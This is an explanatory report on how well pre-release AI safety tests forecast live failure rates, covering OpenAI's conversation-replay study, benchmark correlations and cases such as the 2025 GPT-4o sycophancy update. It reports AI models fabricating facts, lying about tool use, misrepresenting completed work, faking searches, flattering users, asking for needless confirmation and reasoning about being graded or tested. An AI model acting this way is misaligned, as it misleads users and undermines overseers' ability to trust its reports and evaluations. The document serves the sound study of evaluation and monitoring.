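Outside researchers can rarely see failure rates in deployment, so they mostly compare safety tests with each other. They can still use these comparisons to work out whether two tests could both predict deployment well. If the two tests' rankings of models are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the deployment ranking can't add up to more than 1. The two correlations therefore can't both be above about 0.71, and if one is 0.9, the other is at most 0.44.

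*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the tests by what their creators said they measured. Model rankings on safety tests in the same group were often only weakly correlated. BBQ-accuracy, a common test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A developer who used it to estimate deployment safety might be learning mostly about how well the model reasons.

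Two tests can agree much more closely when they measure the same behaviour. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a set of newly generated harmful prompts with an overall safety score that combines nine older tests. The correlation between the two rankings of models was −0.04. It rose to 0.85 when the comparison included only the older tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Some of the excluded tests scored models on content moderation, and models that refused almost everything did badly on these.

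Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar pattern for agents. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of harmful compliance. But its ranking of 18 models had almost no relation to their ranking on R-Judge, which measures whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records as harmless. (A weak model can do well on AgentHarm simply by being unable to finish the harmful task.)

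The same researchers at first thought they had found a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18. In a quarter of the random sets of seven they drew from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer relying on its own record may have even fewer models. Two points are enough to fix a line, so a line fitted to only three models gives little information about how far models tend to fall from it. Under the usual assumptions, a 95% interval for the next model then extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.1 if there are 20 earlier models.

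A test that ranks models well may still not show how much harm to expect, because a 1% failure rate matters far more for a common kind of request than for a rare one (*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 2026).

### Transferability scores

Machine-learning researchers face a related problem when they choose which network trained on one dataset to reuse for another task. Training every candidate takes a lot of computation, so they have invented *transferability metrics*, which are quick calculations meant to predict how well each will do. An evaluator might hope to use a similar metric to choose among proxies.

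Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, compared 23 of these metrics in more than 42,000 experiments on 16 image datasets. Six measured the distance between the source and target images or averaged such distances. Most of the others used labels from the target task, for instance to check how well the network's features separated the target categories. The researchers tested how well each metric predicted the final accuracy of the reused network and how much better it did than the same network trained from scratch. The comparison with training from scratch is closer to the question of negative transfer.

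None of the 23 distances did well in every setting. The best at predicting final accuracy when both the images and the task changed was among the weakest when only the images changed. Often, the target that was closer by these measures had the lower final accuracy. The researchers suggest that this is because a distance doesn't measure how difficult the target task is. Distances were better at predicting the gain from reusing a network, especially when only the images changed.

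Sorkhei and colleagues found that, of the 24 methods, only a simple nearest-neighbour check had a positive average correlation with the results in every experiment. They split the target's labelled training images into 80% and 20%, then gave each image in the smaller part the most common label among the 200 most similar images in the larger part, judging similarity by the network's features. The score was the share of labels that were correct. It was still unreliable for individual datasets. When only the network's design changed, the score's correlation with the gain from transfer ranged from 0.04 to 0.87 across 12 targets.

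The nearest-neighbour check needs labelled examples from the target, so a developer couldn't use it for a new model before release. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, propose a score that doesn't need labels. They briefly train the network on its own predictions for the target data and measure how much its weights change. A small change suggests that the network already suits the target. They report results comparable to metrics that use labels, but the score ranks networks by how easily they adapt and doesn't estimate how often they will fail.

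*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) also questions the evidence for these metrics. Many papers test them on the same set of 11 networks, which includes large and small versions of the same designs, and the large ones usually perform better. Singh and colleagues applied one fixed ranking, based mostly on size, to every dataset. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.91 on average, while the best metric scored 0.57. When they removed the extra versions, almost every metric got much worse. They also found that the same gap of 0.09 in one metric's scores could mean a difference in accuracy of either 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

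Kazemi and colleagues found that the source matters too. One metric's average correlation fell from 0.562 to 0.143 when the networks had learned from CIFAR-100, a smaller set of photos, instead of ImageNet. Sorkhei and colleagues used one size of each network and four different sources, so these criticisms apply less to their results. But anyone who proposes a similar score for safety tests should first show that it predicts better than a trivial assumption, such as that the new model will fail as often as the last one.

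### Pocock's criteria

Medical researchers who borrow control patients from an earlier trial can also judge that trial by how its organisers ran it. The statistician Stuart Pocock set out six criteria in *The combination of randomized and historical controls in clinical trials* (1976). The table pairs each criterion with questions about an AI test. These pairings are only an illustration and have no track record as a checklist.

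| Pocock's criterion for earlier control patients | Possible questions about an AI test |
|---|---|
| They received the same, precisely defined standard treatment | Did the test use the same model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards that users will get? |
| They took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules | Are the conversations recent, and could any deployment conversation have been included? |
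| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | Did the same graders use the same definition of failure? |
| Their important characteristics were similarly distributed | Is the mix of users, languages, topics and conversation lengths similar? |
| The same organisation ran the study with largely the same investigators | Did the same team run the test and the live monitoring, with the same software? |
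| Nothing else suggests that the results would differ | Is there any other known difference, such as a sign to the model that it is being tested? |

Asking these questions can reveal problems that comparing inputs would miss. In the medication example, an evaluator who asked whether the test conversations were as long as real ones would have noticed that the test ones each stopped after one reply. An evaluator who asked these questions would also have ruled out OpenAI's missing-image test as a guide to GPT-5.2's overall rate of deception, because the test contained only one unusual kind of request.

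Taken literally, the criteria would also rule out OpenAI's other deception tests, since none had the same mix of requests as live traffic. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) made the criteria more flexible by turning them into a structured set of questions about how researchers measured outcomes, who took part and where, and whether the disease or its treatment had changed. The answers help a researcher decide whether and how to use the earlier data. An AI evaluator could similarly keep a test that differs slightly from deployment and allow for more bias in its results.

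Seeing the test results first can bias the evaluator's answers to these questions. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* gives the example of three earlier trials in which 15%, 20% and 25% of control patients responded. A researcher can usually find a respectable reason to leave out the third, such as old data or a slightly different definition of response. Leaving it out lowers the average from 20% to 17.5%, which makes the new treatment look better. In 2025, British regulators proposed requiring researchers to commit in advance to their choice of outside control patients. A developer that has already seen its test results could make the same mistake by finding fault only with the tests on which its model did badly.

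### What can reject a proxy, and what can approve one

A developer can reject a proxy before release if it leaves out an important part of deployment, or if its tools, graders or safeguards differ from those in deployment in ways likely to affect the result. The developer can also reject a proxy with a long record of failing to predict how earlier models behaved. A large difference between test and deployment inputs isn't enough on its own, because it may have nothing to do with failures.

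Before deployment outcomes exist, it is harder to approve a proxy test as close to deployment than to reject one. Comparing inputs isn't enough, because failure rates can differ tenfold even when the inputs match perfectly. Transferability scores aren't enough either, because the ones with the best record need labelled data from deployment, which doesn't exist yet. A checklist covers only the differences that someone has thought of.

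Records of earlier models come closest to showing how well a proxy test matches deployment, because they include real deployment outcomes. Suppose a developer knows the proxy bias for several earlier models, and the new model's bias is equally likely to fall at any rank among them. With three earlier models, the chance that the new model has the largest bias is one in four. It takes 19 earlier models to bring this down to 5%. With a record that long, the evaluator could defend a limit on the new model's bias, which isn't possible with data from one proxy and a small live sample. But the calculation assumes that the new model comes from the same group as the earlier ones, which may not hold because developers usually release a new model after changing something.

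## How well did proxy tests forecast ChatGPT's misbehaviour after release?

People outside AI companies can rarely compare a safety test with what happened after release, because the companies keep live failure rates private. In June 2026 OpenAI published an unusually detailed comparison, in which Williams and colleagues forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave and then measured how often they did. Replaying old conversations predicted large changes better than hard prompts did, but overall it was no more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

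### How the study worked

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering.

To simulate a release, the researchers took a random sample of the previous model's conversations and had the new model respond to them. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each new response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking graded the new model's responses to real users in the same way to measure the rates of misbehaviour in deployment.

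The paper compared these replays with two other proxies. The first was the "selected prompts", a set of hard prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. These covered only nine of the 20 categories. The second was the previous model's rate of misbehaviour in live use.

The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. These were its main forecasts, and it registered them after the public had started using the model but before it first looked at the live results on April 21.

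### Predicting the direction of change

An evaluator can predict whether a failure will become more or less common by running the same proxy on the old and new models and comparing how often each fails. Williams and colleagues could do this with both replays and selected prompts for 27 changes, covering nine categories across three releases. Their main result covers the 13 changes in which the live failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction correctly in 92% of these cases and selected prompts in 54%.

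| Changes in the live rate | Replays right | Selected prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| By less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All changes except in extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The gap depends heavily on extremist content, the rarest of the nine categories. No model failed on the selected prompts for extremism, so they predicted no change at any of the three releases, and the study counts each of these ties as a miss. This is fair in that a test no model fails can't show which model is worse, but missing a change is a different weakness from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Among the other ten large changes, the two proxies' predictions differed only twice, both times for violent wrongdoing (help with violent crime).

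| Release | Live rate per 100,000 responses | Replay rate per 100,000 | Failure rate on selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 19.7 → 24.9 | 14.8 → 6.2 | 4.1% → 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |

When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate at which ChatGPT helped with violent crime in live use fell by almost half, while the failure rate on selected prompts more than doubled. A developer relying on those prompts would have expected the live rate to rise. The two rates also moved in opposite directions at the other two releases. This could happen if a new model gets worse at handling a few extreme requests but better at handling the ordinary ones that cause most live failures, though nobody has checked whether this explains the results.

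When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, replays mispredicted a small change in violent wrongdoing, their only error in that category. They also mispredicted the change in sexual content at that release, their only error on a large change. The live rate of sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, while both proxies showed a fall.

A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can't restrict its forecasts to those cases. Across all 27 changes, replays were right 74% of the time and selected prompts 59%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% figure among its key points but omits that it covers only large changes.

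### Turning old test scores into a live rate

Selected prompts produce failure rates hundreds of times higher than live traffic, so Williams and colleagues had to convert them before comparing the forecasts. For each category they fitted

log(live rate) = α × log(failure rate on selected prompts) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's test result to get a forecast. This can remove an enormous bias. For harassing content, the fitted line turned GPT-5.4's 21% failure rate on the selected prompts into a forecast of 47.6 per 100,000, which was closer to the live rate than the replay forecast was.

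Three models are very few for fitting a line. For violent wrongdoing, the models that did worse on the test did better in deployment, so the line slopes downwards. The line for sexual content also slopes downwards, so when GPT-5.4 failed slightly more of those prompts than any earlier model, the line predicted that the rate in deployment would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000. It rose to 110.2.

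| Category | GPT-5.4 live rate per 100,000 | Replay forecast | Forecast from selected prompts | GPT-5.2 live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 24.9 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
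| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The registered tests scored each forecast by how much probability it gave to the actual result. If the forecast rate is p and the graders found K failures in N live responses, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Replays scored better than selected prompts in six of the nine categories and also had the better average.

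The researchers used a *sign-flip test* to check whether chance could explain this. If neither method is better, each of the nine differences in score could just as easily have gone the other way. Of the 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs, 24 favour replays at least as much as the real results do, so p = 24/512, or about 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Williams and colleagues warn against calling this result confirmatory, a term for tests whose analysis the researchers fixed beforehand. They were right to correct a mistake in how they had calculated the forecasts from selected prompts, but they found it only after seeing the live results. The registered analysis had given p = 0.006, and the correction made the selected prompts look better. The forecasts they had registered before release gave p = 0.13.

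Almost all of the advantage came from three categories in which the fitted line was misleading or was based on little evidence. In sexual content, the line sloped the wrong way. In non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the selected prompts, and the line gave a forecast 16 times too low. In extremism, no model had ever failed. The comparison is therefore good evidence against this way of using the prompts, but weaker evidence against the prompts themselves, because a developer with more past models could fit a better line.

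### Assuming that nothing changes

Replays did not forecast better than reusing the previous model's rate, which requires no new testing. Replays scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the difference was not statistically significant (sign-flip test, p = 0.66). With either method, the median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 live rate per 100,000 | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2 live rate |
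|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |

The scoring rule penalises an error of a given factor 100 times as heavily for a failure that is 100 times as common, so the result depends mostly on a few kinds of deception. Replays scored better for correctly predicting that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools far more often than GPT-5.2 had, but lost about as much for underestimating how often it would fabricate facts. The fivefold rise in extremist content, which both methods missed, hardly affected either score.

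The result is also sensitive to a single data entry. In the April registration, the team entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the wrong number, replays did better on average, with p = 0.20. Correcting it accounts for essentially all of the increase in the p-value to 0.66.

Williams and colleagues offer two explanations for why the previous rate did so well: many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and the simulation has its own bias, which matters most when little has changed. Replays came closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. But dividing the categories this way favours replays, because a large change guarantees that the previous rate was badly wrong.

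The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between replay forecasts and live rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. Much of this correlation arises because common failures tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay forecasts correlate with live rates at about 0.88, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

Replays also tended to underestimate misbehaviour, which is the more dangerous error. For GPT-5.4, they were off by more than a factor of two in five of the 20 categories, and all five were underestimates.

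### Why the largest error was so large

"Calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1, meant that the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Replays suggested that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, down from GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers separated the effect of old conversations from that of the artificial test environment, using the replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations described earlier:

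forecast / live rate = (replay rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / live rate)

The first fraction measures the effect of the old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

Using old conversations would by itself have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. For calculator hacking, the test environment must therefore have made the rate too low by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated the replayed responses with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. If they are right, better engineering could remove most of the largest errors.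 Fixing software is also easier for a developer than predicting how people will use a new model.

The age of the conversations may still matter more than this suggests. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods, but now think it may be better to replay only the most recent ones.

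Replays were better at revealing that calculator hacking existed. The team's automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour found it in simulated GPT-5.1 responses, although only in hindsight. Calculator hacking was the only new misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases, so the evidence that the search works comes from a single, fairly common behaviour. The same search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's live conversations. From this, the researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, assuming the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

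### Replaying work that uses tools

Coding agents are harder to replay because their results depend on files and networks that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. To predict how GPT-5.5 would behave, they tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

The model that simulated the tools could look up what happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and search a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services. The researchers then showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close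 to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in this way, its misbehaviour rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge, and later simulations were a little easier to spot. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulations for GPT-5.6 Sol passed for real 42% of the time, and those for GPT-6 Astra 42.6%.

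### Could the model tell that it was being tested?

Williams and colleagues measured three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each record as a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Live traffic | Traditional tests |
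|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the record as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

On all three measures, replays were within a factor of 2.6 of live traffic. For example, the separate copy classified 5.1% of replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Traditional tests had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

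A commenter on a forum post of the study by Williams and colleagues suggested that evaluation awareness often follows a surprise, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing without warning. If so, a simulation that runs too smoothly could produce less awareness than real use. Tool simulation can also produce much more than real use. In its replays of coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation.

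### Public conversations as a substitute

Williams and colleagues also replayed WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final responses to 100,000 of them. The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time.

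Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the live rate, or a factor of about 11. This is useful for telling common failures from rare ones, whose rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, but much less useful for deciding whether a new model is twice as bad as the old one. Across 18 categories, the correlation between the models' rankings on WildChat and in live traffic averaged 0.57.

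WildChat did worst on the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge deception. Hiding this reasoning from them raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

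Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the responses. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and both methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll caution that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, though replacing it with o3, another OpenAI model, barely changed the order. Because both methods are proxies and the comparison included no live rates from the other companies, it can't show that either ranking matches how the models behave with the public.

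### What has happened since

No outside group can fully replicate the study without OpenAI's private conversations, and the company's own later forecasts have been hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave an early replay estimate of about 47 harassment policy violations per 100,000 responses. That estimate was closer to the eventual rate of 63.4 than the revised forecast of 36.5 was. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the simulation so much after publishing its forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with the live rates.

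OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses replays more cautiously. It compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias they share cancels out. When the simulation was checked against GPT-5.5's live behaviour, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI judged that some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. For coding tasks inside the company, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size.

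Other developers use related methods for different purposes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations to test customer-service agents before release. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But they use invented responses for any tool that would change something, so they can't reveal problems in the bank's own systems. Nubank still relies on live trials to decide what to deploy.

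Some criticism concerns how OpenAI interprets its forecasts. Replays for GPT-5.5 showed increases in overconfident answers and in pretending to be human. OpenAI thought these increases might be grading errors but had not yet investigated them. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that a developer without time to investigate should assume the worst. This rule is sensible for safety forecasts, because otherwise a developer could accept the reassuring results and explain away the rest.

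### What the comparison leaves out

The live rates exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, third-party software built on OpenAI's models, and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat for the topics where a bad answer would do the most harm.

The rates also depend on automated graders, which can make the same mistakes on replays and on live traffic. If the graders missed half of all harassment in both, a forecast could match the measured live rate while both were half the true figure. OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the graders, and measured the outcomes. The public registration and the unfavourable results make the study more credible, but outsiders cannot check the underlying data.

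Replays are of little use for measuring rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so the most catastrophic ones need other tests or special sampling methods.

The study also does not test for negative transfer. It compares proxies with each other, but does not check whether combining one with live data gives a worse estimate than the live data alone. The published rates still allow a rough calculation of when this would happen. With a very large number of replays, simply pooling them with live data makes the estimate worse once the replays' bias exceeds one standard error of the live estimate. For harassment, the bias was 26.9 per 100,000, so pooling would have made the estimate worse beyond about 8,800 live responses. For sexual content, which replays predicted better, the threshold would have been about 34,000.

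The threshold for calculator hacking is only about 3,100 conversations. A live sample of that size would contain one case on average, so a forecast close to zero has a similar squared error to the sample's estimate, despite being 21 times too low. OpenAI's two-week check of GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 conversations, far more than any of the thresholds. With that much live data, adding the replays at full weight would have made all three estimates worse.

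## Why can a proxy that looks close to deployment still mislead?

OpenAI replayed real conversations, but its worst forecast probably came from a software difference that comparing prompts could not have revealed. Other evaluators have also been surprised because their tests resembled deployment in the ways they had thought to check but differed in others, such as who was typing, which version of the product they tested, or whether the developer had already trained the model on similar scenarios. Some of these proxies would have passed every statistical screen described so far.

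### The people are missing

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to decide what to tell it and which parts of the reply to believe. A test that gives the model a complete written case skips both steps. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these two steps matter. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

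The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home, such as a search engine. They also ran the scenarios without human participants, either by giving each model the full text or by having a language model play the patient and consult the chatbot.

| Who used the chatbot | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
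|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model read the whole scenario) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real person | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models alone failed to name a relevant condition about 5% of the time, but people using them failed more than 65% of the time. The proxy bias was therefore about −60 percentage points. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people using the models did, and chose the right course of action about as often.

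The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with real people, and they often missed it because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. People then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

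Simulated patients reproduced some of this loss, but their results didn't match real people's scenario by scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none. Bean and colleagues fitted lines to predict real people's scores on each scenario from the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference in simulated scores predicted a ten-point difference in real ones. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. A developer therefore couldn't have corrected the simulated scores with a fitted line.

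The participants were healthy volunteers imagining symptoms, so the study is itself a proxy for how frightened people use these models at home. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. The failure rates are therefore out of date, and the gap between tests and real use may be different for newer models.

All three versions used the same ten scenarios, so comparing the scenarios would not have revealed the problem. A checklist item about who does the typing would have revealed it immediately. An evaluator could also have noticed, before recruiting anyone, that the simulated patients tended to all succeed or all fail at the same task, which real patients seldom do.

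A small trial with real people would have settled part of the question. Suppose 50 people had used the chatbots, with success rates equal to the upper limits in the table. A one-sided 5% test against the 300 simulated conversations would have rejected the simulated score for naming conditions about 97% of the time, but the score for choosing a course of action only about half the time, because that bias was half as large. A small sample works much better for screening here than in the earlier chatbot example, where failures were rare and the biases were about one percentage point.

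### The product is different

A company's chatbot combines a model with default instructions, search tools and filters. A tester who reaches the model without going through the chatbot may test it without some of these.

In October 2026, the firm Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the study for the American public broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), says that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. About 5.9% of all answers contained a mistake that might cause someone to miss a deadline or try to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's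 Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had done part of the research through an API, which lets developers send prompts to a model from their own software. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The testers replied that they had separately tested Claude through the API and on the web and found its answers comparable.

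Neither statement shows whether the figure describes what voters saw. Anthropic identified a real difference between the test and the product but did not say how much it changed the error rate. The testers ran the right kind of check, but how much it shows depends on how many answers they compared. Suppose they had compared 50 separate answers from each interface and found a third wrong in both. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −18 to +18 percentage points, so Claude could still be wrong much less often on the web. Asking the same questions through both interfaces would usually narrow the interval, as would asking more questions.

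Pocock's first criterion, adapted to AI, is that the evaluator used the same system prompt, tools and safeguards as the public. Checking this before the test began would have revealed the problem. The evaluator could also have avoided it by collecting all the answers from the chatbots' public websites, though this would probably have been slower.

In NPR's own test, reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. When the reporters pressed them, for instance by saying they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini listed candidates for some of the invented voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. This objection concerns the mix of prompts, or covariate shift, and it matters only if someone uses the test's rate to estimate the rate in deployment. NPR's transcripts are enough to show that the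 refusals can fail. This concerned an expert at the Brennan Center, who told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates has to work every time.

The right failure rate also depends on whom the estimate is about. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concern elections or voting. If a third of these contained an error, they would add only 0.17 percentage points to the failure rate across all US conversations. But an election official wants to know how often voters who ask about elections get an error, and the other 99.49% of conversations are irrelevant to that rate.

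### Nobody measured the behaviour that went wrong

An evaluator can measure the wrong thing even when testing the right product on the right people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, or overly agreeable. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

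OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before releasing a model update. Its offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with everyone else's, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

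The A/B test was about as close to deployment as a proxy can be. Users had real conversations with the actual product, so comparing the test's inputs with those in deployment would have revealed almost no problems. But OpenAI's A/B tests track ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and people can like a response because it flatters them. Testing ten times as many users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update, but it would not have fixed this problem.

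OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests used the same kind of rating as one measure. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not its advice is good, so the test was less independent of the training than it seemed.

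No screen based on the outcomes OpenAI had measured could have caught this, because such a screen compares the same outcome in two settings. The company could have caught it by listing the behaviours it wanted to prevent and checking that it had a test for each. Sycophancy would have been on the list, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it.

OpenAI now says it will block releases on the basis of testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. This rule would have prevented the mistake, but it is hard to say how well it will work in general. The company does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so an evaluator can't tell how much weight to give their unease.

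### The model recognises the test
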